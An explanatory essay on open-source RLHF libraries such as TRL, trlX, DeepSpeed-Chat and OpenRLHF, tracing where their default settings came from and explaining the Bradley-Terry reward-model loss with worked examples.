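# Open-source RLHF libraries and the design defaults they encoded

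## How models are trained on preferences, and what a library default is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI developed the now standard form of the method between 2019 and 2022. Since 2020, a few open-source libraries, chiefly TRL, trlX, DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF, have let other people use it without implementing it themselves. Each library's developers have to settle many details in advance, from the format of the data to the value of a coefficient. These choices are the library's defaults, and a user can leave nearly all of them unchanged.

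### The three-step recipe

The usual reference for the recipe is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Much of the later interest came from its main result, that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *OpenRLHF* (2024), the paper on the library of that name, presented the same three steps as the "classic" way to train a large language model.

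The documentation for torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, has a toy example short enough to follow through all three. The prompt is "What do I do when I have a hole in my trousers?" The two candidate answers are "Fix the hole.", which is marked as better, and "Take them off."

**Supervised fine-tuning** starts from a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Given the trousers question, it might continue with another question instead of an answer. So people write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 of them in the InstructGPT work, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. The resulting model is the starting point for the *policy*, the language model that the later steps train. We write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy produces answer y to prompt x.

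In imitation, the training objective treats an invented fact and a slightly odd choice of synonym as the same kind of error, a weakness that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes. The demonstrations also include no bad answers, so nothing in the data counts against "Take them off.", and the policy may give it a substantial probability after this step.

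At this stage, people compare answers instead of writing them. A *reward model*, r(x, y), takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a score. If people prefer "Fix the hole." to "Take them off.", training pushes the first answer's score above the second's. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the comparisons are noisy and the reward model learns something like the tendency of a group.

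In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. No person looks at these answers during the loop, which makes long runs inexpensive but also means the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores highly and people would not want. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, warned that optimizing their sentiment reward without any constraint would lead to incoherent text.

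To address this, they kept a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model* π_ref, and penalized the policy for moving away from it. They measured the distance with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over answers that the policy itself produces.

KL(π, π_ref) = average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers y drawn from π

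Suppose the two trousers answers were the only possible ones, the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5, and training moved the policy to 0.9 for "Fix the hole." and 0.1 for "Take them off." The log ratios are log(1.8), about 0.59, and log(0.2), about −1.61. Their average, weighted by how often the policy produces each answer, is the divergence, about 0.37. It would be zero if the two models were identical. In practice, there are too many possible answers to list, so training code has to estimate the average from answers the policy generates. An estimate from a single sample can be well off, and in this example it would be either 0.59 or −1.61 instead of 0.37.

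The charge enters the reward through a coefficient, β:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

With β at 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts about 0.03 points from the reward for "Fix the hole." in the example. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores are meaningful.

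The last model is the *value model*, V(x, y_<t), which uses the prompt and the tokens produced so far to predict the reward still to come. The reward model scores only finished answers, so PPO needs the value model to help tell which parts of an answer helped. PPO compares the actual outcome with the value model's prediction, which removes some of the noise. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value model its own parameters after finding that sharing a network with the policy could damage the policy early in training, and they initialized it from the reward model.

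That makes four models. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used the same size for all four in their experiments for *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and they describe typically having to load three or four models into GPU memory as a practical burden. Two later methods use fewer models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) still generates answers, but it replaces the value model with a comparison of several answers to the same prompt.

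### What counts as a default

The shortest script in *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's TRL library, specifies only a model and a dataset. When it runs, the library fills in the other settings with defaults, including a learning rate of one millionth, a batch size of eight examples per device, three passes over the data, a cut-off at 1,024 tokens and dozens of other values.

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026), a study of seven training frameworks, defines a default strictly, as something that is on when the user changes no settings. Pan distinguishes this from a conditional default, which comes on once the user enables a related feature, and a core option, which the user has to select. Pan calls settings that alter how the main algorithm works "switches", and counts experimental features and worked examples ("recipes") separately because they are not part of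 a framework's main code.

That narrower definition works well for counting which published methods reach users. But a library also fixes some choices that have no setting, because its code supports only certain models and data. For tracing design choices, it is therefore more useful to define a default broadly, as what a library does when the user leaves a setting alone, including which components it offers ready-made. These defaults exist at three levels, and the DPO trainer has an example of each.

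A **structural** default determines which models and which data columns exist. The DPO trainer expects a preferred ("chosen") and a dispreferred ("rejected") answer, normally with the prompt in its own column. This format is a design choice, and early researchers collected their data in other formats. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four answers. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. A user with rankings must split them into pairs to fit these columns, which can harm training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, their reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together. TRL also accepts some other formats, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists single answers with a true-or-false label and chains of reasoning with a label on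 every step.

An **algorithmic** default determines the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. In Hugging Face's DPO trainer, `loss_type` defaults to "sigmoid", the loss from the original DPO paper, which is based on the Bradley-Terry model. Fourteen other values are available.

A **numerical** default is a preset value for a coefficient, such as the same trainer's β of 0.1. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

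Defaults at some levels take much more effort to change than others. Changing β only requires typing a number, and changing the loss only a word, though choosing the loss sensibly means reading some of the papers behind the list. Changing the structure may mean switching to another trainer or writing one. Researchers therefore probably vary numbers most often and structures least, whatever their relative importance. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), a post by the library's maintainers, makes a similar point. According to the post, PPO "made one architecture look canonical", with its policy, reference model and learned reward model, until DPO worked without much of it and showed that parts that had seemed fundamental were optional.

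The levels can overlap. TRL's GRPO trainer also has a β, which defaults to 0.0 according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. At that value the code doesn't load a reference model, which saves memory and time. This numerical default therefore also removes one of the models from the recipe.

Users also can't tell from a settings list where a number came from. TRL's PPO trainer stops each answer after 53 tokens by default. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes the setting only as the length of the response, but the same page bases the implementation on work by Huang and colleagues, and the number comes from the data used in that work. Stiennon and colleagues had kept only Reddit posts with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues reused the data with a tokenizer that splits text slightly differently, and the longest summary came to 53 tokens. Someone training a model to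 write essays therefore gets a limit suited to summaries of Reddit posts, unless they notice the default and change it.

### Defaults, bugs and assumptions

A bug is code that doesn't do what its developers intended or documented. An early version of TRL has a small one. In Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation for version 0.1.1, the description of the learning rate gives a default of 1.41e-5, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks, but the function signature gives 1e-5. One of the two is wrong, and a maintainer can correct it without running an experiment. A default, by contrast, does what its developers intended, and judging whether it is a good choice requires evidence.

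Some defaults look like bugs. Training code pads short texts with a filler token so that every text in a batch has the same length. If a model has no such token, the DPO trainer uses the token that marks the end of a text. Huang and colleagues advise against this common practice. They worry that code which ignores filler during training will also ignore the real end marker, so the model never learns to stop. The trainer's behavior is documented and deliberate, so it counts as a default even if its effect on a particular run looks like a fault.

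Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020), in *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, use "tuning risk" to mean the performance a user loses by leaving a setting at its default. Across 59 datasets, they found settings where the default did no worse than tuning, and some cases where it did better than a search with a limited number of tries. This is evidence that leaving a setting untouched isn't always negligent, but it doesn't show that defaults are well chosen in general. *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested whether library defaults help point an automated search towards good settings, and found no sign that they do across three families of models and five datasets.

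Default settings cause problems when researchers compare algorithms. *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation* (2017) describes a fictional Dr Honeydew, who tests a new classification algorithm against established ones but leaves their main parameters set to one for every dataset. The paper calls for an end to this practice. It also observes that ready-made tools let researchers build classifiers without understanding in depth how they work, which brought in many new users and carried an obvious risk. All three of these studies deal with conventional machine learning rather than language models. They also deal with numerical settings, and a search over coefficients can't reveal that the data should have had another column.

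What Dr Honeydew has made is an assumption. A default is a fact about a library, and an assumption is something a piece of research needs to be true. If a paper reports that a new method beats DPO, and the DPO runs used β = 0.1 because TRL does, then the conclusion needs 0.1 to be a fair setting for DPO on that task. It may well be. The following test separates the harmless cases from the others:

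**A default becomes an unexamined assumption when a result depends on it and the author neither reports, defends nor varies it.**

"Author" here means whoever publishes the result, not the maintainer of the library. An author reports a default by stating it so that readers can object, defends it by giving or citing a reason, and varies it by training again with another value and showing what happens. Any one of these is enough to pass, so the test is lenient. A paper that copies β = 0.1 into an appendix table passes even if no one considered whether the value was suitable.

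Ziegler and colleagues only just count as reporting their PPO settings. Their design matters here because the first versions of TRL's PPO trainer largely followed it. Their paper lists several of the settings, names the existing implementation they used, and adds that they kept "default values for the other parameters", which a reader can look up. It gives no reason for those values. Defaults from an older library were thus already part of the recipe before the first RLHF library existed.

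TRL sets β, the coefficient on the KL term, to zero by default for GRPO. Hugging Face notes that this departs from the original GRPO paper and cites several studies in which training went well without the KL term. A researcher measuring accuracy on mathematics problems can cite that explanation to justify using the default. It isn't enough for a study of how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its starting point, which should at least report β because the KL term would have limited that movement.

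A reader can check in a few minutes whether a paper reports a setting, but finding out whether the result depends on that setting requires changing it and training the model again.

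## The libraries: TRL, trlX, DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF

The history of these libraries starts with lm-human-preferences, the OpenAI code that Ziegler and colleagues published for the work announced in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). TRL began as a rewrite of their method and inspired trlX. DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF took their outline from the InstructGPT paper. By 2024 other developers were comparing their own tools with these libraries. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes an NVIDIA framework, names TRL, trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat as the most notable open-source options.

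### From OpenAI's code to TRL

Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters in their main experiments, but their public code worked only with the 124-million-parameter version. It also left out online data collection, in which people keep judging the policy's answers as it changes and the researchers retrain the reward model on the new judgments. In the simpler, offline version they released, people judge only answers from the starting model. Leaving out online collection made almost no difference for positive or descriptive text, but for summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy from the online version 71% of the time. DeepSpeed-Chat's pipeline later had the same structure as the released code, with one round of reward-model training before PPO starts.

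OpenAI has archived the code, expects no updates, and warns that it may no longer work, according to the project description copied at Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences*.

TRL, whose citation gives the year 2020 and lists Leandro von Werra as first author, filled this gap. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) describes the original TRL as a small PyTorch re-implementation of Ziegler and colleagues' (2019) work, for training on sentiment. According to Hugging Face's documentation for version 0.1.1, the PPO code "largely follows the structure" of that paper. Von Werra rewrote the method on top of Hugging Face's Transformers library, so TRL inherited a design and numerical settings from OpenAI more than it inherited code.

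In TRL's first showcase, GPT-2 was trained to write positive film reviews. As Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the model received the first few words of an IMDB review and had to finish it. A separate classifier, trained to recognize sentiment in IMDB reviews, scored how positive the result was. Each round covered 256 reviews, and the whole run took about two hours on a single P6000, a workstation GPU. Plots of the model's probabilities helped von Werra and others find cases where PPO had exploited quirks in the text-generation code.

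Ziegler and colleagues had run a very similar "mock" task, using excerpts from books and a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Because they knew the true reward exactly, they could check how well their method recovered it from a limited number of simulated judgments. TRL's showcase kept the classifier but dropped the simulated judgments, so the first demonstration of the first RLHF library involved no human or simulated comparisons between answers.

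The settings of this demonstration became the library's defaults. A user's GitHub copy of the early example script, which was written for an older interface, starts the KL coefficient β at 0.2 and sets a target divergence of 6, a batch size of 256, 20,000 steps and four PPO passes over each batch. All five numbers are defaults in version 0.1.1, and Hugging Face's documentation for version 0.4.1 lists the same initial β and target. Anyone who trained a different model on a different task without changing these defaults was using values from the film-review demonstration.

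The script uses the same learning rate and four passes that Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks in the 2019 paper, but its batch size is 256 instead of 1,024. A learning rate that suits one batch size may not suit another, so even an accurately copied value can end up in a setting where it was never tested.

In TRL 0.1.1, users had to write their own training loop, which generated answers, scored them and passed the prompts, answers and scores to a function called `step`. The scores could come from any source, so the reward was the easiest component to replace. PPO was the only algorithm, and the KL penalty was part of the reward calculation. If the user didn't provide a reference model, the trainer created one. The value model was an extra output on the policy network, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had used separate networks. Users who wanted to separate the two had to edit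 the library.

By version 0.5.0, TRL had grown to cover all three steps of the InstructGPT recipe. Its PyPI page for that version describes it as a "full stack" library, with separate trainers for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO. A newcomer reading the page from top to bottom would have seen those steps presented as the normal order of work.

### trlX and larger models

CarperAI, a research group linked to Stability AI, released trlX in 2022. Researchers from EleutherAI, Georgia Tech and other institutions also worked on its 2023 paper. The team wanted to open RLHF to academics, who in its view lacked the datasets and software for it. They designed trlX for people with one GPU, several GPUs in one machine, or a cluster, and trained models with up to 70 billion parameters.

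On the front page of *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, CarperAI thanks von Werra for a library that "initially inspired this repo". CarperAI's tutorial *Implementing RLHF*, published by Weights & Biases, traces the use of RLHF on text back to OpenAI's 2019 release. A configuration from an early trlX run, posted on Weights & Biases, has the same starting β of 0.2, target of 6 and four passes as TRL. That run used the film-review settings on a far larger model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

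trlX really did offer training in one line. The example on its front page trains GPT-2 with a reward that counts how often the word "cats" appears. The user supplies a model name and a function that turns text into numbers, and the library does the rest. Alternatively, the user can supply texts with a reward already attached to each.

Training on human preferences with trlX took more than one line of code. To train a reward model, CarperAI pointed users to autocrit, another of its libraries. In the trlX documentation's example for a helpful assistant, the reward model ran as a separate server on one GPU while training used seven others. For their own experiments with assistants, Havrilla and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on preferred answers, then trained a reward model on pairs, and then ran PPO on 200,000 prompts. Keeping the reward model separate from trlX made the reward easy to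 swap, because the library didn't depend on how the user computed it.

Algorithms were harder to replace. trlX's *Configs* documentation page lists settings for PPO, supervised fine-tuning and ILQL (implicit language Q-learning), which learns from a fixed set of scored texts without generating new ones during training. The paper also mentions A2C, an older relative of PPO. A user could select another trainer by name in the configuration, but only after someone had written it and registered it in the code.

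The Hydra architecture in trlX saves memory by freezing the policy's lower layers and sharing them with the value and reference models. On a sentiment task, Havrilla and colleagues found that they could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward they reached. Freezing also kept the policy closer to its starting point, in some cases so close that they could remove the KL penalty. A KL coefficient β that worked with eight trainable layers, the number in their main experiments, may therefore be too low for someone who trains every layer.

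Their paper is also inconsistent about that value. The main text gives a KL coefficient of 0.005 for both summarization and dialogue, and says it stayed constant for dialogue. The table of settings in the appendix gives 0.01 and a target divergence of 6, which would normally mean that the coefficient changed during training. The same appendix says the coefficient is important for summarization.

### DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and the InstructGPT template

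Microsoft's DeepSpeed team already maintained a widely used library for training large models. It released DeepSpeed-Chat in 2023, after ChatGPT had made many people want a similar model of their own. Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) write in *DeepSpeed-Chat* that they wanted to make RLHF accessible "even for data scientists with limited resources". They aimed to match the three steps of InstructGPT one-to-one.

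DeepSpeed-Chat went furthest in reducing the whole recipe to one command. The user names a model to train, a model to turn into a reward model, and the type of hardware. The script then runs supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and PPO in turn. For a 13-billion-parameter policy on eight A100 data-center GPUs, the three steps took 2.5 hours, 15 minutes and 10.8 hours. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter policy took 2.2 hours on one A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

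Yao and colleagues also advertise a lower figure, nine hours and under $300 for the 13-billion-parameter model on eight A100s with more memory. According to a footnote, this covers only the PPO step, for a single pass over prompts and answers of 256 tokens each.

The example command doesn't name a dataset, so a user who runs it as printed gets the script's default dataset and the preferences of whoever labeled it. That default is arguably more important than any coefficient.

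Another default is the size of the reward model. DeepSpeed-Chat's example pairs a 13-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of 350 million parameters, about 37 times smaller. The example with a 66-billion-parameter policy uses the same small reward model, and training it takes five minutes out of nine hours. A small reward model makes sense for a demonstration of speed, but it may give a large policy more errors to exploit. Huang and colleagues later used equal sizes for all their models. Yao and colleagues measured throughput and model size, and their evidence of quality is a sample conversation, so their results don't show whether the small reward model was good enough.

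DeepSpeed-Chat kept two parts of InstructGPT that other projects often left out. One is a running average of the policy's weights, which the user can choose as the final model. The other mixes ordinary next-word prediction into PPO to stop the policy from losing abilities it had before. Yao and colleagues included both as options because the InstructGPT paper had reported benefits from them. "The standard recipe" therefore already varied between libraries.

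Users could write their own training loop with DeepSpeed-Chat's components, but these were built for a policy and a critic (another name for the value model), and the supplied trainer used PPO. Methods without a critic needed new code, as did some new models. *OpenRLHF* reports that bugs in DeepSpeed-Chat had to be fixed before DeepSpeed-Chat's fast generation engine would run Meta's LLaMA 2.

OpenRLHF appeared in 2023, and its paper followed in 2024. Its developers, who included staff at ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba, built it mainly for models with 70 billion parameters or more. At that size, the four models of PPO no longer fit comfortably on the same GPUs. OpenRLHF uses the scheduler Ray to place them on different GPUs and the fast text-generation engine vLLM to produce the answers. The developers concentrated on generation because it took about 80% of the training time when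 they profiled a seven-billion-parameter model. On 32 GPUs with a 70-billion-parameter model, OpenRLHF took about 4,500 seconds to process 1,024 prompts, compared with 10,400 for a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that the developers had tuned.

OpenRLHF's sample command for PPO runs a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 A100s. Eight generate text, four hold the policy and reference models, and four hold the value and reward models. The command sets β to 0.01. Unlike DeepSpeed-Chat's, it covers only the last step, so the user has to supply a fine-tuned policy, a trained reward model and a set of prompts. Separate scripts handle the earlier steps and other algorithms, including DPO.

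The developers disagreed with TRL about the value model. They followed the InstructGPT practice of starting it from the reward model's weights, and pointed out that this is impossible when the value model shares a network with the policy, as it did in TRL at the time. TRL users therefore could not use an option that the InstructGPT paper recommended, and may not have known it existed. The infrastructure was the harder part of OpenRLHF to remove. Hugging Face's 2026 comparison of libraries lists Ray as a requirement and rates the setup burden as high.

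Later frameworks have mostly competed on scale. verl, a library for reinforcement learning on large clusters, has run models with 671 billion parameters, according to the same comparison. Its defaults also require users to know something about the algorithms. The *Config Explanation* for verl 0.4.1 lists the KL term in the loss as off by default, with a comment that it should be on for GRPO. A user who selects GRPO and misses the comment trains without that term.

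### The four libraries side by side

The values below come from an early documented version of TRL and from the papers on the other three libraries, with one addition for trlX from the early run described above.

| | TRL | trlX | DeepSpeed-Chat | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 0.1.1, documentation from Hugging Face | December 2023 paper by Havrilla and colleagues | August 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues | 2024 paper, *OpenRLHF* |
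| Algorithms | PPO | PPO, A2C, ILQL | PPO | PPO, DPO, KTO, rejection sampling, conditional fine-tuning |
| Reward-model loss | None; the user supplies scores | Pairwise in the paper's experiments; the user supplies scores | Trained on ranked answers, following InstructGPT | Pairwise |
| Starting KL coefficient | 0.2 | 0.2 in the early run; 0.005 or 0.01 in the paper | Not a setting in the example command | 0.01 in the sample command |
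| Hardware | One P6000 for the GPT-2 showcase | From one GPU to a cluster, for up to 70 billion parameters | One A6000 for 1.3 billion parameters; eight A100s for 13 billion | Four RTX 4090s for 7 billion parameters; 16 A100s for 70 billion |

"Pairwise" in the table refers to a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model. Ziegler and colleagues had used a version for four answers. If y_b is the answer a person picked, their formula for the probability of that choice is

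P(y_b is best) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / [exp(r(x, y_0)) + exp(r(x, y_1)) + exp(r(x, y_2)) + exp(r(x, y_3))]

With only two answers, this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. The pairwise loss is therefore a special case of the 2019 loss.

The KL coefficients are hard to compare directly because β weighs a divergence against a reward, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If every score from a reward model doubled, β would have to double too to keep the same balance. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to mean zero and variance one on the starting model's answers. Havrilla and colleagues divided theirs by a running standard deviation, and OpenRLHF's sample command also turns on reward normalization. TRL 0.1.1 had no setting for this, so its β of 0.2 applied to scores on whatever scale the user passed in. The adaptive controller, which changes β to bring the divergence near its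 target, would have corrected some of the mismatch over a long run.

OpenRLHF's 0.01 appears in a sample command, where the user can see it, so it also isn't strictly a default. But many people start by copying the sample, and for them it has much the same effect as a default.

The libraries' own comparisons warrant some caution because the developers chose which features to list. In the table that Havrilla and colleagues published, trlX has a tick for all seven features and no other library has more than four. OpenRLHF has a tick for all fifteen features in its own table. I expect the individual entries are mostly accurate, but they go out of date. The 2024 paper on OpenRLHF lists KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, while Hugging Face's 2026 comparison gives DPO as the library's only preference method.

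### Which components looked essential

In Hugging Face's post on TRL version 1.0, the maintainers describe how the set of components changed, with the learned reward model as their main example. It looked essential with PPO and became optional with DPO. Methods with verifiable rewards, such as GRPO, then changed its form. On mathematics and programming tasks, a short program could check the answer, so a learned model was often unnecessary. The maintainers conclude that any software built around the reward model's original form would have been "obsolete twice over".

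This account describes the libraries' main use well, but the early code was more flexible about rewards than it suggests. TRL's film-review showcase used an existing classifier. According to the PyPI page for version 0.5.0, the score can come from a function, a model, human feedback or a mixture of these. trlX's reward for mentioning cats was a verifiable reward. Neither library's PPO code required a model trained on human comparisons. Users probably came to see such a model as essential because InstructGPT had one, and the tutorials and the three-trainer layout followed InstructGPT.

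The value model was closer to compulsory. Someone using TRL's first PPO trainer could replace the reward with any function but couldn't train without a value estimate. Hugging Face lists the stable trainers in version 1.0 as supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modeling, GRPO and RLOO (a close relative of GRPO), and none of them needs a value model. PPO is still available in TRL, but it isn't on that list. Hugging Face's *TRL*, the package page for version 1.11.0, doesn't include it among the highlighted trainers either. TRL was built to provide PPO, but PPO is now one of more than 75 methods in the library, and a newcomer could easily overlook it.

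Havrilla and colleagues had also found evidence that preference training could work without a reward model. In their ILQL experiments, labeling preferred answers +1 and rejected answers −1 gave better results than using scores from their reward model. They suggested that the reward model sometimes scored the rejected answer higher, which added noise. On the assistant task, ILQL models beat their fine-tuned starting points at least 60% of the time and used a small fraction of the compute PPO needed. They still concluded that such methods fell short of PPO.

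The *OpenRLHF* paper similarly reports that PPO did better than DPO, but its evidence is weaker. With GPT-4 as the judge, its PPO model beat the fine-tuned starting model on 63.5% of 160 prompts and its DPO model did so on 60.1%, each with a standard error of 3.8 points. A gap of 3.4 points is too small to show that PPO did better with so few prompts.

The shift from PPO to DPO also changed what users had to supply. In TRL 1.11.0, a user can start DPO with a single command that names a model and a dataset of preference pairs. The GRPO trainer needs prompts and a reward function, and its example uses a ready-made function that checks whether an answer is correct. trlX offered a similar interface, with an example reward function that counted occurrences of "cats". Researchers now have to consider what people prefer mainly when they choose a dataset, and if they use GRPO with a correctness check,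 they need not consider it at all.

### Downloads and users

On March 31, 2026, Hugging Face reported 3.0 million downloads a month for TRL from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The figures for verl and OpenRLHF were 101,600 and 3,600. If downloads were proportional to users, TRL had about 30 times as many users as verl and more than 800 times as many as OpenRLHF.

The GitHub stars listed in the same comparison give a reason to doubt this. People star projects they like or want to follow. verl had 20,200 stars, TRL had 17,800, and OpenRLHF had 9,200, about half of TRL's total. LLaMA-Factory, a fine-tuning tool, had 69,000 stars but only 25,600 monthly downloads. Stars are a poor count of users too, since starring a project takes almost no effort and people rarely undo it. But if stars and downloads tracked the same group of people, they wouldn't differ this much.

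Download counts can overstate how many people use a library. Automated tests often install a package from scratch every time a developer changes some code, and cloud jobs may do the same each time they start, so a single researcher can account for hundreds of downloads a month. PyTorch's torchtune had 370,900 monthly downloads when its latest release was 11 months old, and automated installs probably accounted for many of them. Download counts can also understate the number of users, because a whole laboratory may share one installed copy.

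Users of both trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat are instructed to install them by copying the code from GitHub, which PyPI doesn't count. The figures therefore exclude some users, which makes it hard to compare these two libraries with TRL at the height of their popularity.

Other people use TRL through tools that depend on it. Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular fine-tuning tools, build on TRL's trainers, and Hugging Face says they have thousands of users combined. LLaMA-Factory runs PPO and DPO through TRL. Installing one of these tools usually installs TRL too, so the download count includes people who may not know they have it. They can still inherit TRL's defaults for any setting the tool doesn't set itself. Hugging Face says TRL's full reach is hard to measure because most deployments are private and it can't see most dependent projects.

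The 3.0 million total has another problem as a measure of the influence of RLHF defaults, because TRL includes its supervised fine-tuning trainer in the same package as its DPO and GRPO trainers. Someone who uses only supervised fine-tuning never encounters a KL coefficient or a preference loss, but adds to the total in the same way as someone who trains with DPO every day.

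## The Bradley-Terry reward model

Libraries that train a reward model on human comparisons almost always use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Sports analysts use the same formula to turn match results into team ratings. A reward model learns to rate answers in the same way, with a person's choice between two answers treated as a match result.

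### From comparisons to scores

Written out, the formula that turns a difference between two scores into a probability is

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If a reward model scores "Fix the hole." at 2 and "Take them off." at 1, it predicts that about 73 people in 100 will prefer the first answer.

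Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Averaged over the dataset, the loss is

L = − average of log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

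The trousers pair contributes −log(0.73), or about 0.31, to the loss. If the two scores were swapped, it would contribute 1.31. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability the model gave the recorded choice: 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence hardly change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward.

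Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so the data determine only the differences between scores. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because people normally compare two answers to the same prompt. If an answer to a question about trousers scores 3 and an answer to a question about taxes scores 1, the comparisons give no reason to think the first is better, because the gap depends on how the network happens to generalize.

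The scale of the scores, by contrast, affects the model's predictions. Doubling every score would raise the prediction for the trousers pair from 73% to 88%. When trlX divides rewards by a running standard deviation, it discards this information about the reward model's confidence.

Reward models also have far less data per item than sports ratings do. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. The Arena data they cite had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. The method works only because a neural network computes the score from the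 text and can apply what it learns from one answer to similar ones. Assuming that a true reward exists and is sufficiently smooth, Sun and colleagues prove that the network's estimate converges to it, up to a constant, with enough comparisons.

### Two columns and one number

TRL's reward trainer makes this model the default through its data format and loss. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the dataset should contain only two columns, "chosen" and "rejected". Each holds a full text, so in the trousers example both begin with the question and only the answers differ. The code usually reads each text's score at the final token. The trainer then subtracts the rejected score from the chosen one and applies the loss above, so a user who has the two columns can train a reward model without seeing the formula.

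The format cannot record a tie. When a judge finds two answers equally good, either the judge has to pick one anyway or whoever builds the dataset has to drop the comparison. The format also cannot record the strength of a preference, so a narrow choice between two good summaries looks the same as a choice between a correct answer and an abusive one.

A dataset can preserve some information about the strength of a preference if several people judge the same pair. Suppose seven out of ten people choose "Fix the hole." If the dataset includes a row for each person's choice, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% probability of choosing that response. If it includes only one row for the majority's choice, that row is the same as if all ten had agreed, and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

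The two columns also leave out who judged and why. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labelers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If labelers had recorded their reasons, a developer might be able to find and remove the rows they judged this way.

Libraries later added two options to the loss. By version 0.8.6, TRL accepted a third column containing a margin, a method that Hugging Face takes from the paper on Meta's Llama 2. By version 0.11.2 it also offered score centering. The documentation for Swift, another fine-tuning library, gives a formula with both:

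loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m) + λ (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

The margin m restores some information about strength of preference. With m = 1, a score difference of 1 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. Hugging Face's example computes the margin by subtracting the rejected answer's rating from the chosen answer's, so it requires rated answers. Even with a margin of zero, the loss is lower when the chosen answer scores higher, so a zero margin doesn't represent a tie.

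Centering addresses the arbitrary constant by adding the second term, which is smallest when the two scores sum to zero and so pulls the average score for each prompt towards zero. With only one pair per prompt, this needn't change the difference between the scores. But it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because two terrible answers to one question will be centered on zero just like two excellent answers to another.

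Hugging Face's TRL leaves reward centering off by default and uses a coefficient of 0.01 in its example. Swift also leaves it off. EasyDeL's reward config has the same setting, `center_rewards_coefficient`, but defaults to 0.1, so someone who moves a training script from TRL to EasyDeL without setting this value will train with a different loss.

### The assumptions behind the formula

Sun and colleagues point out that the early RLHF papers didn't explain what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes about judges, and they derive it from one set of assumptions. They assume that every answer has a fixed true score, and that each judge adds a personal bias to each score and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, with the same spread for all prompts and answers. A normal distribution would give the older, related Thurstone model.

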